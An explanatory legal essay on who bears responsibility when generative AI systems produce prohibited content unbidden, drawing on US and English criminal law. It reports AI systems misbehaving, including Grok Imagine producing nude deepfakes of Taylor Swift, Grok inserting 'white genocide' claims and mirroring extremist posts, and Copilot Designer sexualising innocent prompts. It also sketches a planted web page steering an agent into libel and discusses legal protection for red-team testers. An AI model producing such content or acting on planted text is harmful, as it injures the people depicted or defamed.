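# Intent-based and output-based responsibility for prohibited content that AI systems produce unbidden

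## What does it mean for an AI system to produce prohibited content unbidden?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video and computer code from a person's instructions. The output sometimes contains material that criminal statutes, civil law or the service's own rules forbid, such as a sexual image of a real woman or a false accusation against a named man, even though the person neither asked for it nor meant to obtain it. Courts, legislators and AI companies must then decide who is responsible for this unbidden output. They can base responsibility on what someone intended or on what the system produced. The choice mattered less for older media because a person who wrote a libel or took a photograph generally knew what it contained, whereas someone who prompts a generative system learns what the output contains only after the system produces it.

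It is not always clear how much a user has asked for. The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes the reporter Jess Weatherbed's August 2025 test of Grok Imagine, a picture and video generator from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", referring to the California music festival, and received more than 30 still images. She opened one in which Swift wore a skirt and a halter top, tapped the button for making a video, and chose the preset "spicy" over "custom", "normal" and "fun". In the video, the generated Swift stripped to a thong and danced.

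In the BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, Weatherbed says she "in no way asked it to remove her clothing". Her typed words support this. So does the fact that the generator returned blank squares when she asked for nude pictures outright, since a user might conclude from this that the service did not supply nudity. Her use of the "spicy" preset is evidence against her claim. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that Grok described the preset as adding "provocative elements", and one user had already posted that it had undressed an AI-generated model. Yet with some of the other Swift images, the preset produced only swaying and suggestive gestures. The most natural reading is that a person who picks "spicy" wants something suggestive and leaves the degree to the system.

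Weatherbed was also running a test. Her team picked Swift because sexual deepfakes of her had spread widely in January 2024, and they assumed that any safeguards would protect her first. They expected the safeguards to work, but anyone who tests a safeguard allows that it may fail. A user who pressed the same button again after seeing the first clip would be in a different position, only because they now knew what it could produce. The BBC could not independently verify the results. It noted that Gizmodo had obtained similarly explicit clips of other famous women, while some clips were blurred or blocked.

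Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, attributed the decisive intention to xAI. She told the BBC that the content was misogyny "by design" because the company could have prevented it and chose not to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has used her phrase to argue that responsibility should not rest solely with the users who prompt Grok. xAI certainly meant its "spicy" button to supply something suggestive, but it is less clear whether the company meant to supply nudity of real people, since its acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses.

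That policy was also the clearest prohibition the clip broke. In Britain at the time, according to the BBC, generating a pornographic deepfake was a crime only if it depicted a child or was used as revenge porn. A wider offence was not yet in force. Prospect reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament on 12 January 2026 that it would take effect that week. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to share explicit images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice (Hawkinson, 2025, *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*). An adult who made the clip and showed it to nobody would have broken xAI's rules but none of these laws as they then stood.

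### Four situations, and the people in them

Such a case can involve up to five parties. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product. The user prompts it or sets it running. A third party is anyone else who triggers an output or suffers from it, and the victim is the person the content harms. In the Swift test, xAI was both developer and deployer, and Swift was the victim.

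| Situation | What the user wanted | Where the prohibited content came from | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The prohibited content | The user's request | Developer and deployer, whose system complied; victim |
| Added | Something lawful | The model, or the deployer's settings | Developer; deployer; victim |
| Agent-produced | A finished task | A step that the user neither ordered nor, often, saw | Developer; deployer; victim |
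| Third-party-triggered | Something lawful, or nothing at all | Somebody else's text or prompt | The third party; developer; deployer; victim |

Unbidden content contrasts with content that a user requests. In January 2026, for example, users were uploading photographs of women and children and asking Grok to undress them. Grok could also post the results directly to the social network X (Fedorczyk, 2026). The episode led to litigation over who had made the images, but it was clear what the users wanted.

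A much clearer example of added content than the Swift clip comes from Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator. According to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), he wrote that the prompt "car accident" would randomly produce pictures that included a sexually objectified woman, though nothing in the prompt hints at sex. OpenAI had developed the underlying model, DALL-E 3, and Microsoft had deployed it in its own product. Jones said that people who used the same model through OpenAI's ChatGPT did not get the same harmful images, because the two companies had added different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented the output even though the flaw lay in OpenAI's model.

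An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a user asks an agent to write up a job applicant's background, and the finished file falsely accuses the applicant of fraud. The user asked for the file but not for the libel in it. If the agent wrote the accusation because a rival of the applicant had planted it on a web page for such systems to find, the libel was also triggered by a third party. The four situations can overlap, and the Swift clip lies somewhere between requested and added content.

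### Where unrequested content comes from

AI systems produce prohibited content unbidden partly by chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. Image generators typically start from random noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random starting number. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts were refused on some runs and answered, fully or partly, on others. Responses were least consistent where the harm was debatable, above all in requests for copyrighted text. Because the prompts asked for harmful content outright, the experiment does not show how often innocent requests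 produce it. But it does suggest that a rule that looks only at outputs could treat two people differently when they typed the same words with the same intent, because only one of them happened to receive prohibited content.

A model reproduces associations in its training data, including ones that no user has in mind. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) acknowledged that an early version of the model occasionally produced suggestive images from prompts with no sexual meaning, such as one about a leisurely picnic in a park. The problem was worst in images of women, and the company cited research showing that some image collections contain disproportionately many sexualised pictures of women. The early version also sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named. By launch, OpenAI had cut the rate of suggestive images to 0.7 per cent on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. Jones's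 complaint about Microsoft's product, which was built on the same model, came five months after launch.

Many services also rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In ChatGPT, a language model expanded short requests into detailed ones for DALL-E 3. OpenAI conceded that this could alter their meaning, and the language model sometimes added people to scenes when the user had mentioned none. Google turns on a similar tool by default for several versions of its Imagen model. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows a two-sentence request for a painting of a raccoon in a top hat becoming two long and different descriptions, each with colours and lighting that the user never specified. Google's programming interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Someone who writes a longer prompt may never see the instructions that produced the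 picture, which matters if a prosecutor or a moderator later treats the picture as evidence of what that person wanted.

Deployers also steer outputs through presets and modes. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that, on prompts written to elicit violations, 22 per cent of the images from the standard mode broke OpenAI's policy before filtering, compared with 6.7 per cent from a mode that reasons first. Deployers give the model standing instructions too, in a system prompt that the user usually does not see. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounted that it did so when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got the same subject when she posted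 a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. Golbeck had already inferred something of the kind, because chatbot answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. Her reasoning applies more widely, since content that turns up for everybody suggests an instruction rather than sampling, which would produce it only now and then. Political commentary of this sort is mostly lawful, but a faulty system prompt could also add defamation to an answer.

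Finally, a model takes in text that other people wrote. An agent that opens a web page reads its text along with the user's request, and may adopt the text's tone or act on instructions in it. In July 2025 an update to Grok brought back obsolete instructions that led it to mirror the posts it was reading on X, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Users who asked Grok questions controlled neither the posts nor xAI's update. The same is true of most of the causes above, because users choose their words and sometimes a mode, and the companies choose nearly everything else.

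### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers grade blame by state of mind, or mens rea. The standard American version is section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for legislation that the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, issued in 1962. Most US states use its classification, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's project website. The classification has four grades of fault. Strict liability, which requires no fault, is a fifth level below them.

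Suppose a baker sells a cake containing nuts to a customer with a nut allergy. She acts with intent, which the Code calls purpose, if she puts the nuts in to make him ill. She acts with knowledge if she only wants to use up her almond flour but is aware that he is practically certain to fall ill. She is reckless if she knows that nuts may have got into her flour and sells him the cake without warning him, because she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She is negligent if the danger never occurs to her, though a reasonable baker would have read the warning on the sack. Under strict liability, she is liable even if she read the label, it listed no nuts, and the mill had packed the wrong flour.

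In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court listed purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence "in descending order of culpability". Justice Elena Kagan explained that purpose and knowledge involve "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm" (quoted in The ALI Adviser), whereas a reckless or negligent person shows too little concern about a risk. Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person is aware of the risk. The Model Penal Code also requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence, a higher bar than civil courts usually set.

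Two of the Code's rules are important for AI outputs. Recklessness is enough when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, and the prosecution must prove fault for each element of the offence separately. A person can therefore choose a preset on purpose and still lack any guilty state of mind about the nudity that follows. A user who picks "spicy" in the hope of nudity acts with purpose. Knowledge would be hard to establish, because the Code requires practical certainty and the preset produced nudity only some of the time. Someone who had read the reports and used the preset anyway looks more like the reckless baker, provided that the risk had no good justification. A journalist checking a product's safeguards may well have one. A user who had heard nothing was at most negligent, and the person who typed "car accident" into Copilot Designer was not negligent at all.

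### Two rules and three consequences

Under intent-based responsibility, a person answers for an output only if they meant it, knew of it or consciously risked it. Under output-based responsibility, the output itself triggers the consequence, whatever anyone intended, as with strict liability. Negligence fits neither category, because it requires no proof of anyone's mental state but still excuses a person who was careful.

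An intent-based rule protects Jones's innocent user, but it also protects someone who wanted the nudity and can point to a blameless prompt, and it offers the victim little when no person intended the harm. An output-based rule avoids the need to establish what anyone intended, but it holds some people responsible for content the system produced by chance.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the consequences of being found responsible. The state can punish with a fine, a prison term or a criminal record. A company can owe a victim compensation without having committed a crime. Services mostly decide for themselves when to remove content or sanction accounts, though a statute can compel removal, as the Take It Down Act does. A service can apply both intent-based and output-based rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects each finished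 image and blocks it if it violates policy, even when the request passed the earlier checks. The only account suspensions it mentions are for ongoing patterns of biological misuse, which are evidence about the person behind the account.

A mistaken conviction can take years from an innocent user's life, which is much more serious than losing one picture to a mistaken block. xAI could have deleted the Swift clip without deciding what Weatherbed intended when she chose "spicy". But a prosecutor who charged a user over a similar clip, under a statute that requires intent, would have to prove what that user intended.

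## When is a user guilty of having content they did not ask for?

Courts in the United States and England presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, even if the statute does not mention one. Joe Morissette, a Michigan scrap dealer, took spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury treat that belief as a defence, and the jury convicted him of taking government property. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Justice Robert Jackson tied criminal guilt to a person's ability to choose between good and evil, and someone who believes property is abandoned has not chosen to steal it.

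*Staples v. United States* (1994) applied the presumption to possession. Harold Staples owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said it had never fired that way for him. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It reasoned that many Americans lawfully own guns, so owning one does not warn a person that they may be committing a crime, and that the offence carried up to ten years in prison.

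The leading English case is *Sweet v Parsley* (1970). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the conviction. Lord Reid wrote that when a statute does not mention the defendant's state of mind, courts must presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of people who were in no way blameworthy. Someone who receives an image they did not ask for is in much the same position as Sweet, because they too provided the setting for an offence without knowing about it.

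### Why courts sometimes dispense with a guilty mind

Courts make an exception for public welfare offences, which regulate dangers such as contaminated food, impure drugs and unsafe buildings. Joseph Dotterweich ran a drug company that shipped mislabelled and substandard products. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew about the shipments. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that people who buy medicine cannot protect themselves, so Congress could put the risk on those who at least have a chance to find out. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld $250 in fines against the president of a supermarket chain for rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated its sanitation to others. A manager who was powerless to prevent the violation would have had a defence.

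*Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1985) set out the test that English courts use to decide whether an offence requires a guilty mind. The case concerned a collapse on a building site and was decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard Hong Kong's appeals. Lord Scarman held that courts should presume a guilty mind is required, and that this presumption is particularly strong where an offence is "truly criminal". A statute can displace the presumption only if it does so clearly and deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Strict liability must also serve the statute's purpose by making people more vigilant. The builders lost even though the offences carried up to three years in prison, so a heavy penalty does not always rule out strict liability in English law.

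Most of these reasons do not apply to the user of an image generator. Dotterweich could have inspected his stock, but a user cannot inspect a picture before the system makes it. A conviction for possessing an abuse image also carries far more stigma than a fine for a dirty warehouse. These reasons apply more readily to the company that trains and runs the generator, whose criminal liability raises separate questions.

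### Why speech offences need knowledge

American courts have another reason to require a guilty mind when the forbidden item is a book, a picture or a message. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to have an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it.

Justice William Brennan's argument is now known as the chilling-effect argument. A bookseller who can go to jail for a book he has not read will sell only books he has read. He can read only a fraction of his stock, so he will sell fewer books, and many of those he drops will be lawful. His customers then lose access to books the city had no power to ban, without the city ever having to show that any book he dropped was obscene.

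Brennan answered the objection that guilty booksellers will claim ignorance. He wrote that a jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so prosecutors do not need a witness who saw the bookseller reading the book.

The argument against strict liability is in one way stronger for users of generative AI than for booksellers, because a bookseller can read a doubtful book before he stocks it, but a user cannot see an output before the system produces it. Under strict liability, a user could stay safe only by avoiding every prompt that might produce prohibited content, including requests for medical illustrations or for scenes in a novel about abuse. The argument is also weaker in one way, because a cautious user mostly limits their own work, while a cautious bookseller limits what a whole neighbourhood can read.

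In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Court applied similar reasoning to a statute on child pornography. Rubin Gottesman's company had sold tapes of the performer Traci Lords filmed before she turned 18. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped or received such material, and in the most natural grammatical reading, "knowingly" applied only to the shipping or receiving. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that under this reading, a pharmacist who returned a customer's developed film without looking at it would be guilty. The Court therefore required that the defendant know both that the material was sexually explicit and that the performer was a minor.

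*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) set a lower standard of fault for threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer, and the state courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court required at least recklessness, meaning that the sender must be aware that others could regard the words as threats and send them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan acknowledged that requiring purpose or knowledge would protect more lawful speech, but she thought it would let too many people who make threats escape. If an AI assistant adds a threat to a user's letter to a debtor and the user sends it unread, the user is probably careless, but *Counterman*'s rule protects them unless they knew the assistant might do this.

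### An illegal image from a lawful prompt

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a travel brochure picture of a family on a beach, and one of the results is an obscene image of a child. The federal provision that most clearly applies, whether or not the image looks real, is 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It applies to anyone who "knowingly" produces, distributes, receives or possesses such an image. It expressly includes computer-generated images, and the child depicted need not exist.

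It is debatable whether the user or the company produced this image, but even if the user did, they did not do so knowingly. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal. This user was aware only of asking for a beach. In X-Citement Video, however, the Court suggested that people who film a real minor may be guilty without proof that they knew the minor's age, because they meet the performer in person and can check. That reason does not apply to a user who types a prompt, since they meet nobody.

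A user receives an image when it arrives, before they know what it shows. The guilty mind must accompany the act, so a user who discovers the content a minute later has not committed the offence of knowingly receiving it.

Possession continues over time, so it can begin innocently and become a crime if the user learns what the file is and keeps it. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to count thousands of images in a man's browser cache, the folder where a browser automatically stores copies of pages, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew of the cache or could control its files. The same reasoning would protect a user whose generator saved a hundred pictures to a folder they never opened, but not one who saw an image and kept it believing that AI-generated pictures are legal, since knowledge of the facts is enough for guilt.

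A user who looks at the image and deletes it has still knowingly possessed it for a few seconds. Section 1466A provides a defence if the defendant had fewer than three such images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to them. The defendant must not have kept the images or let anyone else see them. Section 2252A(d), part of a companion statute for images of real children and computer images that are virtually indistinguishable from them, provides a similar defence.

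The two-image limit suits a person who opens the wrong email attachment better than a person using an image generator, which may return dozens of pictures at once, as Grok Imagine did for Weatherbed. If three of the beach pictures were illegal, the user would lose the defence no matter how quickly they deleted them. A service may also keep a copy in the user's history after the user deletes the download, and a court would have to decide whether reasonable steps include deleting that copy too.

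The more serious limit is that the defence covers only simple possession. Someone who has an image has usually received it first, and section 1466A gives no defence for receipt. A first conviction for receipt carries at least five years in prison, while possession has no minimum. In practice, an innocent user therefore depends mainly on the word "knowingly". If the user has already seen the image, the defence helps only if prosecutors charge possession.

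The First Amendment also protects some possession. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, faces charges of using the image model Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of children and of sending some to a minor. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge (Law.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). It relied on the Supreme Court's decisions in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *Stanley* protects a person who has obscene material in their own home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) denied that protection for images of real children, because banning possession helps to destroy the market for abusing them, but *Ashcroft* rejected the government's arguments for treating wholly virtual images the same way. The judges had "some concerns" about applying these decisions to modern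 image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could revise them.

The ruling does not help a user whose image shows a real child. As the court noted, Free Speech Coalition left open the status of innocent photographs that someone alters to look sexual, because they affect the interests of real children. Anderegg also still faces charges of production and distribution. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Hall Approved, 2025), a case about anime images, the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that a conviction for receipt violated the First Amendment because the drawings depicted no real children. A person can thus have a constitutional right to keep an image at home and still face prosecution for receiving it. Only a user who did not know what was coming has a defense to that charge.

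### How English law differs

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that in England and Wales it is a crime to make an AI-generated child abuse image or to possess one, even at home. English courts define "making" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that downloading an indecent photograph of a child counts as making one, because it creates a new copy. This reading would cover anyone who opened an email attachment without knowing it contained such an image, so in *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002) the court required that the act be deliberate and that the defendant know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child.

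In *R v Harrison* (2007), the defendant visited adult pornography sites, and illegal images of children appeared in pop-up windows that he had not opened. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for making the images because he knew that the sites generated pop-ups and that these were likely to include such images. Harrison is probably the closest precedent for an AI system that adds prohibited content to a lawful request. It suggests that a user is innocent the first time this happens but may be guilty later, once they have learned what the system is likely to add.

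Parliament attached several defences to possession, in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. They differ from the American one.

| | United States, section 1466A | England and Wales, section 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Image the defendant never saw | Prosecutors must prove knowing possession | Defence if the defendant did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect |
| Image the defendant saw and discarded | Defence if the defendant promptly destroyed or reported it | Defence if someone sent it without a prior request and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
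| Number of images | Fewer than three | No limit |
| Good reason for having it | No defence | Defence if the reason was legitimate |

The English defence for discarded images has no numerical limit, so it is more useful to someone who receives a large batch. It is harder to apply, though, because lawmakers wrote it for post and email, where one person sends something to another. A court would have to accept that a generator "sent" the picture and that a request for a beach scene was not a "prior request". The second point should not be difficult, because the user requested a different picture, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not remove the doubt. Its new offence of possessing an AI tool made for creating abuse images includes a defence for people who received the tool without any request "for it". Its new offences of possessing certain violent and other extreme pornography use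 the older wording, which lacks those two words. None of these offences had come into force in the published text of the Act.

As in the United States, the defences do not cover every charge. Section 160 does not apply to making, which carries up to ten years in prison, compared with five for possession. A user charged with making must rely on the mental element from Smith and Jayson.

English law protects users more when their systems generate sexual images of adults. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to intentionally create such an image without the person's consent, and section 66F makes it a crime to request one. The 2026 Act adds an output-based consequence to these intent-based crimes. Once the provision is in force, a court that convicts someone of requesting an image will be able to order them to delete any picture of the victim that they obtained as a result,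 "whether or not it is what was requested".

### Deliberate ignorance and repeated prompts

If guilt requires knowledge, people could escape it by taking care not to find out. Courts prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough, because a reckless person is aware only of a substantial risk.

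A user may be wilfully blind if they know that a modified model often produces illegal images, have it fill a folder overnight and never open the folder. Forgetting to check one's downloads is not wilful blindness. A user who gets an illegal image, runs the prompt again and looks at the result is not wilfully blind either, because they are not avoiding finding out what the model produced.

Repeated prompting is also evidence of what the user knew and wanted. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California murder case in which two dogs killed a neighbour. Marjorie Knoller walked the dogs through her building unmuzzled despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other animals or got out of control. The incidents made it hard to believe that she was unaware of the danger, though they did not show that she wanted anyone to die. A jury could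 reason similarly about a user who had seen a prompt produce illegal images several times. If the user also kept the images, the jury could infer that the user wanted them.

Running the same prompt 20 times after it produces illegal content is evidence that the user wants that content. Rerunning it once is much weaker evidence, because people routinely rerun prompts when the first picture is poor, and a user may reasonably think that a shocking result was a fluke. Rewriting the prompt to exclude the illegal content is good evidence of innocence, even if the content appears again.

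Guilt is harder to judge when a user generates images in large batches. Suppose that one in 50 images from a certain prompt is illegal. Any given image is probably lawful, but a user who orders 200 has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one illegal image. If they know the rate, they are practically certain that the batch will contain one, which counts as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this "statistical knowledge", and argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that it is usually less blameworthy than knowledge about a particular victim. For example, a construction firm may know that a worker will probably die on a large project, but it does not commit murder by going ahead. If criminal law treated statistical knowledge as full knowledge, a user of a slightly faulty generator would become guilty just by making enough images.

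### People who test safeguards

Safety testers often have this knowledge. In red teaming, they imitate hostile users to find out whether a system will produce forbidden material. Someone who runs thousands of hostile prompts expects some to succeed. Their motive is good, but under a statute that requires knowledge, a good motive is no excuse unless the statute contains a defence.

Prosecutors charged Larry Matthews, an American journalist, with sending and receiving child pornography, and he said he had been researching a story. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment gave him no defence even if this was true. English law is somewhat more lenient, because a legitimate reason is a defence to possession. But in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer who claimed to be doing research, the High Court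 advised courts to treat such claims with scepticism. The defence also does not cover making an image, which a tester probably does by getting a model to produce one.

Britain has begun to address this by authorising testers in advance. In November 2025 the government announced that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to check models before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The technology secretary said this would ensure AI systems "can be made safe at the source". Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, presented the necessary amendments to the House of Lords that month (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

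The resulting provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for people the Secretary of State has authorised, but do not themselves protect anyone. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, both Houses must approve the regulations in draft. Authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and breaking a condition can be made a crime punishable by a fine. The defences can cover a long list of offences, including those on indecent images of children, sexual deepfakes of adults and extreme pornography. The list omits two of the Act's own new pornography offences, one of which concerns images of sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16, but the Secretary of State can add them later.

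Authorisation makes it hard for an offender to pose as a researcher after an arrest, which was the High Court's worry in Atkins. But it favours organisations with lawyers and a relationship with the government. A reporter like Weatherbed might not test a new product if she had to apply for permission first.

American federal law offers testers less protection. Section 1466A has no exception for testing, and its deletion defence does not cover production. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has urged Congress to create a safe harbour, which would protect testers from prosecution if they met set conditions. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the Stanford research behind the proposal and notes that models for the general public may produce such images inadvertently. Pfefferkorn made the case again in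 the New York Times after the Grok undressing episode of January 2026. According to Newser's summary, she compared AI testers to the security researchers who break into computer systems to find their flaws. The Justice Department did not protect researchers acting in good faith until 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. It did so through a policy on whom to charge, without changing the statute, so a later administration could withdraw the protection.

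Pfefferkorn mainly argues that fear of prosecution stops companies from testing thoroughly. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, recommends in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that testers copy what real offenders do while staying within the law, but what offenders do is often illegal. Testers can check whether a model produces related but lawful material and infer from that whether it would produce illegal material, but the inference may be wrong. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour would remove a company's excuse for not testing, but it would not make an unwilling company want to test.

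An output-based ban would deter testers more than existing law does. Existing law mainly threatens testers who look for illegal images or expect to find them. An output-based ban would also threaten a tester who got an illegal image by accident while checking something else, such as whether a model draws public figures. Under Lord Scarman's last condition in Gammon, strict liability is justified only if it makes people more vigilant. A food company can be vigilant by inspecting its warehouse, but inspecting a generative model means producing outputs, so the ban would punish people for the checks it ought to encourage. A legislature could exempt authorised testers, but people discover many faults through ordinary use.

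Under American law, an ordinary user who attaches the illegal image to a bug report may lose the deletion defence, because they have let someone other than a law enforcement agency see it. It is safer to describe the fault to the company in words and give the image only to the police.

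## When can a company be punished for outputs that nobody there wanted?

Once a company receives such a report, it knows about the fault, and what it does next can matter in a criminal court. But a company has no mind of its own, so courts must decide whose knowledge counts. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a favoured customer. Under the resulting rule, as Just Security summarises it, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

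One rule attributes an employee's guilty mind to the company. If an image generator produces an illegal picture that no employee wanted, expected or chose to ignore, there is no guilty mind to attribute. Prosecutors must instead show that managers consciously ran the risk, or that the company helped a user to commit a crime.

A company can be convicted of a public welfare offence without a guilty mind. The reasoning in *Dotterweich* applies fairly well to AI companies, because they can test their products far more thoroughly than their customers can. But a legislature would first have to create such an offence, and in the United States the offence would face the chilling-effect argument from *Smith v. California*, since a company that feared conviction would block many lawful pictures too.

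### Recklessness and warnings

Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a crash and three people died. They argued that executives knew about a dangerous flaw in the car's design and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The case established that prosecutors can charge a manufacturer that intended no harm, but the acquittal suggests how hard it is to convict one.

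In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and did not charge the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty. A decision not to prosecute does not bind courts, but this one is a bad sign for users of AI systems, because prosecutors blamed the person closest to the machine. However, the driver's job was to watch the road, while someone who asks for a picture of a beach has no comparable duty and cannot foresee that the system will produce a prohibited image.

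Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed her neighbour, is an example of a defendant who ignored enough warnings. The courts disagreed about how much danger she had to be aware of. The trial judge required her to have known that a death was highly probable, while the Court of Appeal required only that she disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. Just Security infers that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and still chose not to add feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Knowing in general that models misbehave would not be enough.

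Shane Jones's complaint about Copilot Designer was specific in this way, but the car accident pictures he described are generally lawful, so Microsoft could ignore him without risking a conviction. If his letter had described illegal images of children, ignoring it would have put the company at far greater legal risk.

Even then, recklessness might not be enough. The Ford, Uber and Knoller cases all concerned deaths, and homicide law punishes recklessness, but section 1466A, the federal statute on obscene images of children, requires knowledge. Without proof of actual knowledge, prosecutors would have to show that managers were wilfully blind, not just that they took a risk. They might do so if managers believed the model was very probably producing illegal images and cancelled the audit that would have confirmed it.

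### Helping a user to commit a crime

A company can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. A user who asks for a beach scene and receives an illegal image has committed no crime, so the company is not an accomplice. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an innocent person to do something criminal, but a company that did not want the image has not caused it wilfully. Complicity still matters because weak safeguards that let illegal content through by accident usually also let people get it on purpose, and the company could be an accomplice to their crimes.

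In American law, an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed. Prosecutors had to prove a similar intent against the managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The Justice Department seized the site in 2018 and called it the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit language from ads before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. The company also capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it pursued the prostitution market after Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others.

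In 2014, prosecutors indicted FedEx for carrying drugs for online pharmacies that required customers to fill out a questionnaire but not to see a doctor. Drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had all warned the company, and it allegedly kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning of arrests and convictions. Its competitor UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the charges after four days without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended the illegal sales. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

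FedEx is weak authority because the case ended without a judgment, but *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) supports the same conclusion. The family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued Twitter and other platforms for aiding the Islamic State, which had used them to recruit. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". That was a civil case, and a criminal court is unlikely to require less.

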